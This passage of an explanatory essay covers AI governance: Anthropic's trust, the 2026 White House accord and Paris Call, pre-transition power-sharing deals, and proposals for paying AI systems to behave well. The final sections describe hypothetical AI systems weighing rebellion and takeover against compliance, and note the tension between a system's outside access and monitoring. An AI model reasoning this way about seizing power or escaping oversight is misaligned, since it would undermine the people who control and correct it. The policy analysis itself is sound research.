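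Public investors therefore cannot remove the trust's power alone, and on this reading neither can the founders. It is hard to say how much protection the employees' vote adds. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's staff would have money at stake if the trust's directors delayed a profitable model. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares weakens their financial motive, but they may still want to win a race against rivals.

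The trust has a binding right to elect directors, but the mission those directors serve is much looser. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against the public good. Experts interviewed for ABC News's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that good. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

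### The White House accord and the Paris Call

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

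Neither deadline had passed by early December, so the accord has no track record yet. The accord creates no legal duty to meet the deadlines. A company that lied about complying could face claims for deceiving customers or investors, but one that openly stopped complying probably could not. The government could still pressure that company in other ways, such as through contracts.

Even a binding rule may not outlast an election if one person can repeal it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order fifteen months later, on his first day back in office.

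More countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but they promised less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The promises are not binding. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so several of the actors most likely to hold power after the transition have promised nothing under it.

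### Why bargain before anyone knows who will win?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that rivals may agree to share power more easily while each still fears losing. Their argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that the first tenth of the world's resources is worth more to a country than the last tenth.

Suppose each side values a share at its square root, and one side has a 20% chance of winning everything while its rival has an 80% chance. The gamble is worth 0.2 to the first side, and a guaranteed 20% share is worth 0.45. For the rival, the gamble is worth 0.8 and a guaranteed 80% share is worth 0.89. Both sides therefore prefer the guaranteed split, and they would also prefer a wide range of other splits to the gamble.

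| Weaker side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most its rival would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

The range of deals both sides would accept shrinks as the winner becomes clearer, so a leader willing to give up a 20% share today may refuse in two years. Even if they make that deal now, the leader could break it after winning and take 100%, which it values at 1, compared with 0.89 for the 80% it would keep under the deal. Because of this commitment problem, the deal needs enforcement, perhaps through treaty-following AI.

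Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If one side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 60% chance, they will insist on at least 64% and 36% respectively. Those shares add up to 100%, so no split would make both sides think they are better off. A leader who values the last tenth of the world as much as the first also has no reason to give up anything for safety.

Forethought's research note on post-AGI agreements extends the argument to other kinds of uncertainty. People who fear being poor after the transition could buy insurance from people who mind risk less. Someone might also think resources would matter far more if a particular moral view were correct. They could give up wealth in futures where that view is wrong in exchange for more in futures where it is right. An AI system that both sides trusted might have to decide which future had come about.

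People could sign away most of their future resources in such deals before they understood what they were doing, and they might be unable to earn them back once AI did most of the work. Forethought suggests requiring people to show they understand the terms, limiting the fraction of future resources they can stake, and cancelling deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. Courts would also need new rules, because contracts over future income are often unenforceable.

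### Can people make credible promises to AI systems?

Some researchers want to pay AI systems for good behaviour, including systems whose goals conflict with ours. The developer would promise a reward now and pay it years later, if the system had worked safely and would spend the money acceptably. By then the developer would already have the work, so the system would have reason to doubt the promise.

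The *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* tries to solve this without giving AI systems legal rights. The developer signs contracts with several people whom the AI system trusts, preferably in different countries. They agree to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay them if the system does what it agreed to do. Each person also promises the system that they will spend the money as it asks. If the developer refuses to pay, they can sue, but no court would enforce their promises to the system. The proposal's author has come to think that most of the credibility would come from the character of particular people.

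Whether a promised reward makes behaving well worth more to an AI system than rebelling can depend on how much the system believes the promise. Suppose rebelling gives it a 5% chance of seizing something worth 100 units, for an expected value of 5, while behaving well is worth 1 without a reward. A promised reward of 10 raises the value of behaving well to 7 if the system puts the chance of receiving it at 60%, but only to 4 if it puts the chance at 30%.

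Commenters on the proposal pointed out that a developer controls most of what a system sees, so the system cannot easily tell a real contract from a fake one. Giving the system freer access to the outside world would make contracts harder to fake, but would also make the system harder to monitor. Others feared that researchers would start negotiating privately with systems that are good at manipulation, or that credible deals would make blackmail easier.

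The timing of payment is also a problem. One commenter would pay AI systems nothing until people can reliably detect dangerous ones, because an untrustworthy system could misuse the money. The author mostly agrees, but would make small, harmless payments earlier, such as giving $100 to a malaria charity at a model's request, to set a precedent.

The proposal is for systems too weak to take over. If the chance of a successful rebellion in the example rose from 5% to 20%, rebelling would be worth 20, and a reward of 10 would be too small even if the system fully believed it would be paid.
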